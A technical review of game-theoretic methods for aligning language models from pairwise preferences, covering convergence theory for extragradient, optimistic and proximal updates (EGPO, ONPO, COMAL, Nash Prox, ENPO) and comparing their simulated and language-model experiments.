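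For an odd number of responses, the determinant of a skew-symmetric matrix is always zero, so Aπ = 0 has a nonzero solution. But the solution gives a policy only if all its entries have the same sign. Suppose the margins are independent and each is equally likely to favour either response. Reversing all of one response's preferences changes the sign of its entry in the solution, and the reversed game is as likely as the original. All 2ⁿ sign patterns for n responses are therefore equally likely, and only two give a policy. The chance of a full-support equilibrium is 1 in 4 for three responses and 1 in 1,024 for eleven. In human preferences, consistent differences in quality make full support even less likely than in this random case.

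Chen and colleagues list the need for a full-support equilibrium as a limitation, and they constructed most of their test games to have one. One could apply the theorem to a smaller game containing only the responses that some equilibrium uses, because that equilibrium has full support there. But a developer would need to know these responses before training. When the equilibrium is unique, the theorem of Wei and colleagues applies even if the equilibrium leaves out some responses, but only with the exponentially small rate.

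Chen and colleagues argue that preference games typically have infinitely many equilibria, in which case the theorem of Wei and colleagues would not apply to them. Games with exact ties or paraphrases do have infinitely many, but a game with randomly drawn margins almost surely has only one. Random games tend to satisfy the older assumption of a unique equilibrium and violate the newer assumption.

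Even where the premise holds, the guaranteed rate is very small for large response sets. The smallest of n probabilities can't exceed 1/n, so the rate is at most of order η²C²/n³. Since no margin exceeds half the total difference in probabilities, C is at most 1/2. For a thousand responses, the rate is at most of order η²/(4 billion) per step. The theorem explains why the update works in small games, but the rate it guarantees is too small to be useful for training over whole responses.

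### Games in which convergence is arbitrarily slow

All these linear rates depend on the particular game. Extragradient with ordinary distance has a 1/√T rate that depends only on the number of responses, but *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optimistic update has no such rate. For every number of steps T, there is a zero-sum game with two choices per player in which the duality gap after T steps still exceeds a fixed constant. This is compatible with Orabona's theorem, which concerns a single game and unlimited time, because here the game changes with T.

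In these games, one player's equilibrium is close to the edge, at (1 − δ, δ) for a small δ. The optimistic update sums all past margins, so a policy that stays near the edge for a long time builds up a large difference in logits, which then takes a long time to undo. The "forgetful" algorithms of the title give less weight to old margins.

A preference game with two responses cannot behave like this. If one response beats the other, the equilibrium always plays the winner, and if they tie, every policy is an equilibrium. But four responses are enough. Let B be the matrix of the row player's winnings in a slow game, with entries between −1 and 1. In the preference game, each response is a pair (i, j) that names a row and a column. A fair coin decides whose row meets the other player's column, and the margin of (i, j) over (i′, j′) is

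(B_ij′ − B_i′j)/4.

Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the margin, as a preference game requires. If a policy gives the rows probabilities p and the columns probabilities q, the margin of (i, j) against it is ((Bq)_i − (Bᵀp)_j)/4, which is a term that depends on i plus a term that depends on j. From a uniform start, the row and column choices therefore stay independent, and they follow the optimistic update for the slow game with step size η/4. The duality gap is half that of the slow game. So no bound on the final policy's gap can depend only on n and T, even for preference games with four responses.

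The earlier paper by Lazarsfeld and colleagues explains why progress near the edge is slow. For small step sizes, they prove that each step after the first lowers the KL divergence from a full-support equilibrium by between 1/20 and 5/4 of

η² × the variance of the margins under the current policy.

A policy that nearly always plays the same response has almost no variance in its margins, so it makes almost no progress, even when it is far from the equilibrium. From this, *Optimistic and Extragradient Updates for Nash Learning from Human Feedback* derives a linear convergence rate for games with a unique full-support equilibrium. The rate is exponentially small in 1/δ, where δ is the smallest equilibrium probability, and the paper proves that this dependence is optimal.

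This appears to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose rate is polynomial in the smallest probability. The two theorems formally concern different classes of games, but that doesn't resolve the apparent contradiction, because the construction above turns the slow games into preference games with full-support equilibria. The theorem of Chen and colleagues therefore applies to these games too, with ε = δ² when both players' equilibria are (1 − δ, δ).

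The theorems are compatible because they describe different stages of training. The lower bound of Lazarsfeld and colleagues covers only the first 1/δ steps, from starting policies even closer to the edge than the equilibrium is. For δ = 1/20, each player starts by giving its rarer choice a probability of at most e⁻⁴⁰, and the theorem shows that the KL divergence hardly changes for 20 steps.

In this game the row player's log-odds move back by about ηδ per step, so its rarer choice needs at least about 800/η steps to return to its equilibrium probability. This number grows only as 1/δ². Near the equilibrium, the KL divergence falls by a fraction of about η²δ²(1 − δ)², or 0.0023η², per step, whereas the exponential factor in the lower bound, e^(−1/δ), is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A bound that shrinks steadily from the first step has to allow for the slow start at every later step. Chen and colleagues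 avoid this by counting the slow start as burn-in, and their bound on its length is far more than 1/δ steps.

The choice of measure matters too. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that for every T there is a game with two choices per player in which all of the first T policies, starting from uniform, have a KL divergence of at least 1/9 from the equilibrium. But in every game of this size with a full-support equilibrium, at least one of the first T policies has a duality gap of order √(log T/T) or less. A developer who could measure the gap could therefore save the best checkpoint instead of the last. Lazarsfeld and colleagues only conjecture that the same rate holds in larger games. The best possible rate is not fully understood even for two-player zero-sum games, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), which studies another variant of multiplicative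 weights.

### Playing the running average

The average policy of the optimistic update has a 1/T guarantee in every preference game, including the slow ones. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, turn this into a guarantee for the final policy by making each player play the running average. At step t:

1. The optimistic update proposes a policy π(t), which nobody plays.
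2. Each player plays π̄(t), the average of π(1), …, π(t), and observes the margins Aπ̄(t).
3. Each player recovers the margins against the unplayed policy as Aπ(t) = tAπ̄(t) − (t−1)Aπ̄(t−1).
4. The optimistic update uses the recovered margins to propose π(t+1).

The third step works because margins are linear in the opponent's policy. The optimistic update receives the same margins it would have received if the players had played its proposals, so its proposals don't change. With η = 1/2, the duality gap is at most 4 log n/T after any number of steps T. This guarantee doesn't require a unique equilibrium or full support.

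The recovery step is useful for separate players who see only their own payoffs. A developer who trains both sides can measure Aπ(t) directly, so the reduction amounts to returning the average policy. With a table of probabilities, this only requires storing the running average and the margins from the previous step. But with a language model, the storage problem returns unless the developer trains a new model to imitate the average, and the theorem doesn't cover the error from that imitation.

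The recovery step also magnifies measurement errors. If each measured margin is off by 0.01, the recovered margin at step 100 can be off by almost 2, nearly four times the largest possible margin. For players who observe only the payoffs of the moves they make, Cai and colleagues therefore let the number of games in round t grow as t⁴. The error then falls only as T^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors, where T is the total number of games played.

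Cai and colleagues also criticize choosing a small β to suit a planned number of steps. The guarantee then covers only the final policy, and they point out that any averaging method could do the same by switching to its average at the last step. This objection is fair for players who care about their results in every round, but a developer cares mainly about the final model, and the regularized method produces a single model without storing the earlier ones.

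### Moving the reference

Another way to remove the bias is to keep the penalty but change its reference. One solves the regularized game, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. Liu and colleagues take this approach in *COMAL* and prove that its final policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game. Magnetic Preference Optimization also updates its reference policy periodically.

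Each round is one step of the proximal point method with η = 1/β, so β no longer has to be small. In Game 2 with β = 0.1, every round adds 1 to the log-odds of the better response. From a uniform reference, the policy plays that response 73% of the time after one round, 88% after two and 99.3% after five. If the original reference gives that response a probability of only 1%, seven rounds bring it above 90% with β still at 0.1.

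This approach stores only the model in training and a copy of the current reference, as in ordinary training with a KL penalty, and each reference can be deleted after its round. Its main drawback is the computation it requires, because every round contains a complete regularized game. In Game 1 with β = 0.1, a round brings the policy about three times closer to the equilibrium, so a hundredfold reduction in distance takes five rounds. If each round uses seven steps of the predictive update, the total is about 70 gradient evaluations, compared with 32 for the optimistic update at η = 1.5. A larger β makes each round easier to solve but increases the number of rounds.

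Chen and colleagues object to nested optimization like COMAL's because a developer has to choose between long inner loops and inaccurate solutions. But COMAL can use existing methods for regularized games as its inner loop, so it requires few changes to a training system that already uses one of them.

Moving the reference also gives up one purpose of the penalty, because after the first round nothing ties the policy to the original model.

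## From exact tables to sampled neural networks

The convergence theorems for extragradient and optimistic updates assume that each step uses the exact margin of every response and that the policy is a table with one logit per response. Neither assumption holds when developers train a language model. They estimate margins from a limited number of comparisons, mostly for responses the model already tends to give, and they adjust network weights that many responses share.

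### Noise floors

One way to estimate a response's margin is to compare the response with m opponents drawn from the current policy. This estimate is unbiased, and its variance is at most 1/(4m). Zhou and colleagues cover this case by adding a random error to every entry of EGPO's payoff gradients. The errors are independent across responses and average to zero. Their size is set by a parameter σ², which acts as a variance and equals 1/(4m) for m comparisons.

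These errors don't change EGPO's linear rate, but they stop the policy at a noise floor. In a long run, the expected KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium is at most

4σ² log(3n)/β,

and the expected duality gap of the regularized game is at most

(8n²/β² + 16/(ηβ)) σ² log(3n).

Suppose there are 10 responses, β is 0.1 and the target gap is 0.01. At the largest step size the theorem allows, the bracket is about 83,400 and log(3n) is 3.4, so σ² must be below 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. That requires about 7.1 million comparisons per response for each gradient. Each step uses two gradients and ten responses, so it needs about 142 million comparisons.

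This upper bound is loose. The n² comes from the same matrix norm that made EGPO's step-size limit so strict. Using the largest entry of A instead replaces 8n²/β² with 2/β², which lowers the requirement to about 300,000 comparisons per response. The bound on the KL divergence is also loose, in that it doesn't depend on the step size η. Weighting one inequality in the proof differently gives a floor of 8ησ² log(3n)/β, which shrinks with η. In the regularized game, a developer can therefore take more, smaller steps instead of collecting more comparisons for each one.

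### When smaller steps don't help

Without the penalty, a smaller step size no longer reduces the error caused by noise. Near the equilibrium of Game 1, an extragradient step shrinks the mean squared distance of the logits from equilibrium by a fraction of about η²/12, while noise adds about 2η²σ². Both effects are proportional to η², so they balance at a mean squared distance of about 24σ² whatever the step size. With 100 comparisons per response for each gradient and ties broken at random, σ² is 0.0025 and the typical distance is 0.245. The starting policy of 40% rock, 30% scissors and 30% paper is at a distance of 0.235, so training would typically bring it no closer to equilibrium. For small steps, the optimistic update settles at nearly the same distance with half as many comparisons per step.

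Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues proved in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) that extragradient with noisy gradients can fail to converge in this way even in simple games of this kind. They proposed making the trial step longer than the real one. The inward pull is then proportional to the product of the two step sizes, while most of the noise depends only on the square of the real step size. The table gives the mean squared distance at which each version settles in Game 1, in multiples of σ².

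| Version of extragradient | Real step η = 0.5 | Real step η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps, no penalty | 25 | 24 |
| Trial step of 1, no penalty | 8.9 | 0.67 |
| Equal steps, penalty β = 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.49 |

The penalty helps because its inward pull is proportional to η, not η². Developers therefore have a reason to keep a penalty even though the look-ahead step removes the spiral without one. A penalty towards a reference that moves during training would provide the same pull without making the bias permanent.

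### Counting single comparisons

EGPO's theorem treats each gradient as a batch of comparisons. Other researchers count individual comparisons in a setting called bandit feedback. In each round, each player draws a response from its current policy, and both observe one noisy result.

The best possible rate depends on what the players see. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) shows that when players see only their own payoffs, the duality gap of their current policies after t rounds cannot in general fall faster than t^(−1/3) on average, or t^(−1/4) if the guarantee must hold with high probability. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) achieves the t^(−1/4) rate. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)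 achieves it for more general strategy sets by having players use the running average of an optimistic update. However, these players observe the payoff of the whole mixed strategy rather than the payoff of a sampled response.

Preference training provides more information because the developer sees both responses. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is enough to restore the t^(−1/2) rate. Its algorithm estimates the whole payoff matrix and solves a regularized version of it at intervals that double in length. The bound on the gap grows with n². *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) reduces this to √n, so reaching a gap of ε takes n/ε² comparisons, up to constants and logarithms, and no method can do better in the worst case.

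For 10 responses and a gap of 0.01, n/ε² is 100,000 for the entire run, compared with EGPO's 142 million per step. But n/ε² leaves out constant factors, which are large. With 10 responses and 95% confidence, the first phase of Zhang's algorithm takes at least 48 million comparisons and only halves the guaranteed gap from its largest possible value. The result establishes how the number of comparisons grows with n and ε, but n/ε² isn't a realistic estimate of the total.

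These algorithms also solve a harder problem than most developers have, because every policy they use to collect data has to be close to equilibrium. Hait and colleagues explain that this is difficult because finding out whether a policy has a weakness requires playing the responses that would exploit it, and those may be poor responses in general. The restriction makes sense for a model that learns from its users while serving them, but a developer who collects comparisons before release can sample poor responses freely.

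More comparisons remove sampling noise but not errors in the preference model that supplies the judgements. If every win rate in the model is within δ of the truth, the equilibrium of the model's game has a true duality gap of at most 2δ, but the policy can still change completely. If people prefer a to b 52% of the time and the model puts this at 49%, the computed equilibrium always gives b instead of a. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this a fragile consensus. They train against the worst preferences within a chosen distance of the estimate, using an optimistic update with extra players for the preferences and the constraint. Their guarantee covers only an average of the iterates, at the slower 1/√T rate.

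### EGPO as gradient steps on a loss

The theorem lets EGPO change every logit directly. To apply the update to a network, Zhou and colleagues rewrite it as a gradient step on a version of the IPO loss. Take an opponent μ and let

v = θ − θ_ref − Aμ/β.

At the regularized equilibrium with μ = π, all entries of v are equal. The loss penalizes differences between them. It draws two responses y and y′ from a sampling distribution q and averages (v(y) − v(y′))². While differentiating, one treats q and μ as fixed, even if they come from the current policy. The gradient with respect to the logits is then 2Σv, where

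Σ = 2(diag q − qqᵀ)

and diag q is the matrix with the probabilities of q on its diagonal.

If q is uniform over the n responses, the gradient is 4v/n, up to a constant added to every entry. That constant doesn't change the policy. A gradient step with a learning rate of ηβn/4 therefore gives

θ − ηβv = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + ηAμ.

EGPO takes its trial step with μ set to the current policy π. It then returns to the θ it started from and takes the real step with μ set to the trial policy π½.

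The developer can estimate this gradient without exact margins. For each pair of responses y and y′, the developer draws an opponent y″ from μ, compares both responses with it, and uses the difference between the two results in place of the difference between their margins. Zhou and colleagues prove that the gradient is still correct on average. Individual samples are very noisy because the loss divides the difference between the results by β. With β = 0.1 and yes-or-no judgements, each target is −10, 0 or 10.

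### What changes when the policy draws the pairs

The derivation depends on uniform sampling. If the current policy draws the pairs instead, Σ becomes 2(diag π − ππᵀ), and the same step changes each logit by

−ηβ nπ(y)(v(y) − v̄),

where v̄ is the average of v under π. Compared with uniform sampling, the change in a response's logit now includes a factor of nπ(y), so rare responses barely move. In Game 2, the log-odds of the better response a move at 4p(1 − p) times the intended speed, where p is its probability. At p = 1%, this is about 25 times too slow. If p is e^(−16), about one in nine million, it is more than two million times too slow.

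The factor diag π − ππᵀ is the derivative of the softmax, and it appears in the ordinary gradient of the payoff with respect to the logits. Mirror descent avoids this factor by adding the margins directly to the logits. Zhou and colleagues tested the factor's effect in simulated games with ten responses, random preferences and exact gradients. EGPO converged linearly, but the version that drew pairs from the policy did not.

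One advantage of drawing pairs from the policy is that each response can serve as the other's opponent, so a pair needs one comparison instead of two and no third response.

Uniform sampling is impractical for language because almost every string of tokens is meaningless. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues raise this objection to EGPO in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, the March 2026 version of their paper on Nash Mirror Prox. Zhou and colleagues had already replaced the uniform distribution in their language-model experiments. They wanted to sample uniformly from meaningful responses only, and approximated this by generating text from the current model with top-k sampling (k = 10) and a temperature of 2. Top-k sampling limits each choice to the model's ten most likely tokens, and the temperature replaces the token probabilities with their square roots before renormalizing.

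The resulting distribution is flatter than the policy but far from uniform. If two responses have 64 tokens, the maximum length in those experiments, and each token of the first is twice as likely as the matching token of the second, the policy generates the first about 2⁶⁴ times as often. At temperature 2, the ratio is still about 2³², or four billion, if the normalizing constants are similar. A response with any token outside the top ten never appears in a pair. Sampling this way breaks the exact equivalence with EGPO's update, but the loss is still zero at the regularized equilibrium.

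The learning rate raises a related problem because its formula, ηβn/4, includes the number of possible responses, which is unusable for text. Zhou and colleagues instead chose a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so it is unclear which η their training run corresponds to or whether that η satisfies the theorem's limit.

### Shared weights and adaptive optimizers

In a network, changing a weight to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. To first order, a gradient step multiplies the intended change in the logits by a matrix K. Each entry of K measures how strongly a pair of responses depends on the same weights, so K is the identity for a table, where responses share no weights.

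If K is fixed and positive definite, so that the weights can change the logits in any direction, the circles around a full-support equilibrium become ellipses, and extragradient with small enough steps still spirals inward near the equilibrium. But a network's K changes as its weights change, and a network with fewer weights than possible responses cannot adjust all logits independently, so it may be unable to represent the equilibrium.

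The problem is also no longer convex. The payoff is linear in the probabilities but not in the weights, so the gradient can be close to zero at a bad policy, even with a table of logits. In Game 2, for example, the payoff is an S-shaped function of the log-odds of a, and it is almost flat when a is very rare.

The optimizer also changes the step. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which Zhou and colleagues used. Adam divides the gradient for each weight by its typical recent size. Near an equilibrium, exact extragradient steps get shorter because the margins approach zero, but Adam scales small gradients back up, so the policy keeps moving by similar amounts until the learning rate falls.

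Adam also averages gradients over time, typically keeping 90% of the old average at each step, which works against the look-ahead. If the real step in Game 1 uses such an average and the trial step uses the current gradient, then at η = 0.5 the distance from equilibrium grows by 3.7% per step instead of shrinking by 1.0%, because the average lags about nine steps behind while the trial policy is only one step ahead. A smaller step slows this growth but doesn't stop it. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the distance still grows by 2% per step, and the policy converges only when η is below about 0.15. This calculation leaves out Adam's rescaling, so it doesn't predict how a real training run will behave, but it does show that adding a trial step to a standard optimizer doesn't guarantee convergence.

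### A theory for policies with parameters

Tiapkin and colleagues begin with the simplest method a developer might use, without the two-step update. Their self-play policy gradient samples two responses from the current policy, compares them once, and adjusts the weights to favour the winner, with a correction for the KL penalty. Its sampled gradient equals that of the IPO loss with pairs drawn from the policy, apart from a constant factor and a cap on extreme values.

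Their theorem replaces convexity with conditions on how the weights determine the policy. Three constants matter:

- G limits how far the policy can move for a given change in the weights.
- L limits how quickly the gradient can change.
- m guarantees that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from its best response. Specifically, the squared length of the gradient is at least 2m times the suboptimality (half the duality gap of the regularized game), up to an error for what the network cannot represent.

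If βm ≥ G², updates with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1/(2L) reduce the suboptimality by a constant factor per step, down to a floor set by the representation error.

The proof requires βm ≥ G² because the objective changes during self-play, unlike in ordinary optimization. Each step changes the opponent and therefore the best response that defines the suboptimality. A strong penalty limits how much the best response can change.

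The required penalty is very strong. Near the uniform policy in a game with three responses, m is about β/3 and G² is at least 8/27, so β must be at least 0.94, whereas Zhou and colleagues used 0.1. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, since near the equilibrium of Game 1 the exact method converges for every positive β if the learning rate is small enough. Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the method needs the condition in general. In their experiments with small β, the suboptimality sometimes rose during training.

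With sampled comparisons, the proof also requires batches that grow in proportion to the number of steps taken, because noise in a step moves both the policy and the best response, and a shrinking learning rate alone does not control this in the proof. For a table of logits and a single prompt, reaching a suboptimality of ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons. For many prompts and a more general class of policies, the bound is about 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.01, these come to about ten thousand and a hundred million comparisons, ignoring constants.

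The conditions for the more general class, taken literally, still exclude typical language models. They require every change in the weights to affect the policy, but large networks usually allow changes that cancel out. For example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it can leave every output the same.

### Nash Prox

To remove the condition on β, Tiapkin and colleagues place the policy gradient inside a proximal point method. Outer step k adds a second penalty, with weight β/λ, for moving away from π(k), the policy from the previous outer step. The total penalty weight in the inner game is then β(1 + 1/λ), which is as large as the theorem requires if λ is small enough. Ordinary self-play can solve the inner game approximately, and that solution becomes π(k+1).

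Unlike in COMAL, the fixed reference keeps its own penalty throughout, so the method converges to the regularized equilibrium and retains its bias. The number of comparisons has the same order as for the policy gradient alone, and the theorem allows any β up to 1, but the outer loop is slower. With β = 0.1 and a total penalty of 1, λ is 1/9, and the guaranteed factor of 1/(1 + λ/2) per outer step reduces the KL divergence a hundredfold in about 85 outer steps.

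Nash Prox is the practical version. It merges the inner and outer loops by keeping a second set of weights, the anchor, which follows the trained weights slowly:

anchor ← (1 − κ) anchor + κ (trained weights).

After each batch of comparisons, the trained model takes one gradient step on an IPO loss that penalizes divergence from both the reference and the anchor. A κ of 0.01 corresponds roughly to 100 gradient steps per outer step. Tiapkin and colleagues found that reducing κ during training helped. Their theorem covers the version with separate loops, not this one.

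The anchor can do the job of a trial step, which this method lacks. It is an average of past policies, and the average of points on a circle lies inside the circle, so a pull towards the anchor is partly a pull towards the centre. In Game 1, with no penalty for leaving the reference, an anchor penalty weight of 1, η = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% per step. A hundredfold reduction then takes about 880 gradients, almost the same as the 894 that extragradient needs. Training against an old opponent, by contrast, makes the spiral worse.

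Tiapkin and colleagues, who developed Nash Prox, compared the methods in a simulated game where a small network chose responses to many prompts. Nash Prox reached the lowest suboptimality. EGPO's trial step, which is enough to keep training stable in a table, did not keep it stable in this game. The comparison used an anchor penalty ten times the reference penalty and was run by Nash Prox's developers, so it is weak evidence of how well each method would do with equally careful tuning.

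### Responses that training never sees

All these methods can learn only about responses that appear in some comparison. In Game 2, suppose the reference gives the better response a with probability e^(−16) and β is 0.00625. The regularized equilibrium then gives response a with probability 1/2. Exact mirror descent raises the log-odds of a from the first step because it uses the margin of every response. A method that samples from its own policy needs about nine million responses, on average, to produce a for the first time. A trial step doesn't help, because the trial policy is almost as unlikely to produce a.

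Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, turn this observation into a lower bound for INPO, the modified mirror-descent method for the regularized game. They construct a game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gap stays above a fixed constant for all T rounds if

4N(T + 1) ≤ δe^(1/(4β)),

where N is the number of samples per round. The bound is exponential in 1/β, so the weight of the penalty decides whether it matters. At β = 0.1 the right-hand side is less than 13 and rules out almost nothing. At β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the method can fail with up to 900 million samples. Developers who reduce β to shrink the bias run into this limit. The result concerns one constructed game and doesn't show that real prompts are this difficult.

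Nan and colleagues propose Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), which adds a second policy, the explorer, to choose informative responses. Each round has three parts:

1. ENPO draws pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimates how often each response beats the current policy.
2. It fits the next policy to a mirror-descent step based on these estimates. An extra term rewards the policy for giving high probability to its own recent responses, which keeps it close to the previous policy.
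3. It chooses a new explorer that favours responses on which the current policy could still differ most from some alternative, given the data so far.

The sum of the duality gaps over T rounds then grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors, without the exponential dependence on 1/β. The theorem assumes a finite set of candidate policies that contains the equilibrium and nearly all the required mirror-descent steps. Its guarantee applies to a policy chosen at random from all rounds, or to the best of them, but not to the last. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, with about a million needed in round 100 alone.

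Finding the best explorer exactly is infeasible for a language model, so the practical version, Direct ENPO, approximates it without a separate search and takes a few gradient steps per round on the combined loss.

EGPO's high-temperature sampling is a cruder form of exploration. In the example above, a temperature of 2 raises the chance of drawing response a from one in nine million to about one in 3,000. Raising the temperature therefore improves coverage as well as making EGPO's sampling closer to uniform. But it spreads the extra samples over all unlikely responses, most of which are poor, whereas ENPO directs them to the comparisons that could still change the policy.

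## What the language-model experiments found

Simulations test the theory more directly than language-model experiments do, because researchers can compute the duality gap in a simulated game and see whether a method approaches the equilibrium, whereas they can only compare a trained language model with a few other models. The language-model experiments show whether a look-ahead still helps when training involves sampling, shared weights and standard optimizers.

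### Simulated games

Zhou and colleagues generated random games with ten responses and win probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They ran every method with exact gradients on a table of logits, at penalty weights β of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, using the same step size for all methods at each β. EGPO's duality gap in the regularized game fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected under linear convergence. Nash-MD also converged linearly but levelled off at a larger gap, and Nash-MD's policy-gradient version converged only when β was large.

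EGPO's lead was largest at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, mirror descent with the same penalty performed about as well, although EGPO computes two gradients per update. The step sizes help to explain this. Near the equilibrium of Game 1, the outward drift of mirror descent is η/(24β) times the inward pull of the penalty. In these runs, that ratio is about 0.8% at β = 0.001 (η = 0.0002), 8% at β = 0.01 (η = 0.02) and 4% at β = 0.1 (η = 0.1). The drift that EGPO's second gradient corrects was therefore largest, relative to the pull, at β = 0.01. A larger step at β = 0.001 would probably have given EGPO a bigger advantage there.

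The run at β = 0.1 also used a step size above the limit in EGPO's theorem, which is 0.047 for ten responses. EGPO converged linearly at about twice that limit, which supports the earlier conclusion that the factor of n in the limit comes from the proof.

Chen and colleagues tested the optimistic update without a penalty, using tables with 10 responses and networks that chose among 100. They report that it did best in both settings. The comparison favoured it, however, because most of the games had a full-support equilibrium and methods with a fixed penalty can't eliminate the bias their regularization introduces.

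Tiapkin and colleagues found that EGPO's trial step helped with a tabular policy but not with a neural network. The tabular test was rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.01 and a reference policy that gave the three responses probabilities of 61%, 33% and 6%. EGPO followed a steadier path, especially early in training, than online IPO, which takes plain gradient steps on the IPO loss. Later, Nash Prox, which uses a slowly moving anchor, did better. The suboptimality of all three methods sometimes rose during training.

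The neural-network experiment used games with 100 responses and a random 2 × 2 matrix as the prompt. No Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences in these games. A network with 128 hidden units per layer was trained to choose good responses to every prompt, again with β = 0.01. In the 2025 version, Nash Mirror Prox was no better than online IPO after 500 updates. With an anchor that moved more and more slowly, it pulled ahead after about 1,000 updates, and its lead grew up to 50,000 updates. EGPO remained unstable, and online DPO diverged.

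The 2025 runs used a single learning rate of 0.001. The 2026 version tried five learning rates for each baseline and averaged over 25 random seeds instead of 10, so poor tuning is less likely to explain its results. But the network runs used Adam, and the rock-paper-scissors runs used plain gradient steps. Adam's averaging of past gradients can cancel the benefit of a trial step even when the policy is a table, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the network or the optimizer caused EGPO's instability.

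### The language-model tests at a glance

The four main tests used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The training judge picks the winning response during training, and the final judge compares the finished models.

| Method | Starting model | Training judge | Final judge | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | Gemma-2-2B | Fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B | The same model | 10 epochs |
| ONPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Preference model based on Llama-3-8B | GPT-4 | 3 rounds |
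| ONPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | The same preference model | GPT-4 | 5 rounds |
| Nash Mirror Prox | Gemma-2-2B | Fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned on the same preferences | 60,000 prompts, once each |
| Nash Prox | Gemma-3-4B | Fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-27B, following written instructions | 80,200 prompts, once each |

### EGPO on Gemma-2-2B

EGPO is the only one of these methods that takes a literal extragradient step. Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on example answers, and used the result as both the starting policy and the reference. They then trained the policy with β = 0.1 on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, with responses of at most 64 tokens. They measured its win rate against the reference after each of ten epochs, then compared the best two checkpoints of each method directly.

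| Opponent | EGPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| Reference | 76.9–77.4% |
| Nash-MD, policy-gradient version | 73.6–74.2% |
| Online IPO with pairs drawn from the policy | 64.8–66.2% |
| Mirror descent | 56.4–57.9% |
| Nash-MD | 53.3–56.0% |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | 50.6–53.1% |

Each win rate comes from 1,000 comparisons, ten for each of 100 prompts. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error could be as high as 1.6 points. Comparisons that share a prompt are probably correlated, which would increase the error. EGPO's lead over Magnetic Preference Optimization is therefore hard to distinguish from a tie. Magnetic Preference Optimization's results also depended heavily on when training stopped. Its win rate against the reference rose from 58.5% to 71.9% between the sixth and seventh epochs, then fell to 66.3% by the tenth.

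The comparison with mirror descent says the most about the extragradient step, because both methods used the same loss, the same high-temperature sampling and the same β. Picking the best checkpoints doesn't explain EGPO's lead. Averaged over epochs 5 to 10, EGPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the reference and mirror descent won 71.2%. The course of training is harder to interpret:

| Epochs | EGPO against the reference | Mirror descent against the reference |
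|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 55.5% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| 3 | 74.4% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 68.0% |
| 6 | 76.4% | 72.8% |
| 8 | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| 10 | 75.2% | 70.7% |

EGPO did about as well after one epoch as mirror descent did after two, and slightly better after two epochs than mirror descent did after four. It seems to have moved about twice as far per epoch at first. The theory doesn't predict this, because a single extragradient step ends at almost the same policy as a plain step. In the simulations at β = 0.1, the two methods were about equally fast.

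EGPO's early lead may come from a difference in the amount of training per epoch. Zhou and colleagues write that EGPO uses two iterations per policy update, but they match the methods by epochs and don't report how many comparisons each one used. If both halves of the update used the same batch of prompts, EGPO collected twice as many comparisons per epoch. If each half used its own batch, the methods collected the same number of comparisons and EGPO made half as many real updates, which would make its early lead harder to explain. A run of mirror descent with twice the samples or twice the learning rate would help separate these explanations.

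Mirror descent levelled off about five points lower, which extra speed alone doesn't explain. The gap could be a real benefit of the look-ahead, but the learning rate decayed during training and may have stopped mirror descent before it caught up.

Zhou and colleagues used the same model to judge responses during training, select checkpoints and judge the final results. This is reasonable for testing how well each method solves a given game, because that model's preferences define the game. But we can't tell from the win rates whether people would prefer EGPO's responses, or whether training exploited the judge's mistakes.

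### ONPO on Mistral and Llama

Zhang and colleagues used different judges for training and final evaluation. They compared ONPO with iterative DPO, SPPO and INPO on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to a baseline model's on 805 instructions, with a correction for length. Arena-Hard does the same for 500 difficult user queries, without the correction. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10 in 80 multi-turn conversations.

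| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Iterative DPO | 32.0% | 22.2% | 7.35 |
| Mistral | SPPO | 33.1% | 24.5% | 7.51 |
| Mistral | INPO | 35.3% | 25.3% | 7.46 |
| Mistral | ONPO | 42.8% | 29.7% | 7.68 |
| Llama | Iterative DPO | 28.3% | 31.9% | 8.34 |
| Llama | SPPO | 38.5% | 32.9% | 8.23 |
| Llama | INPO | 44.2% | 37.0% | 8.28 |
| Llama | ONPO | 48.6% | 36.4% | 8.40 |

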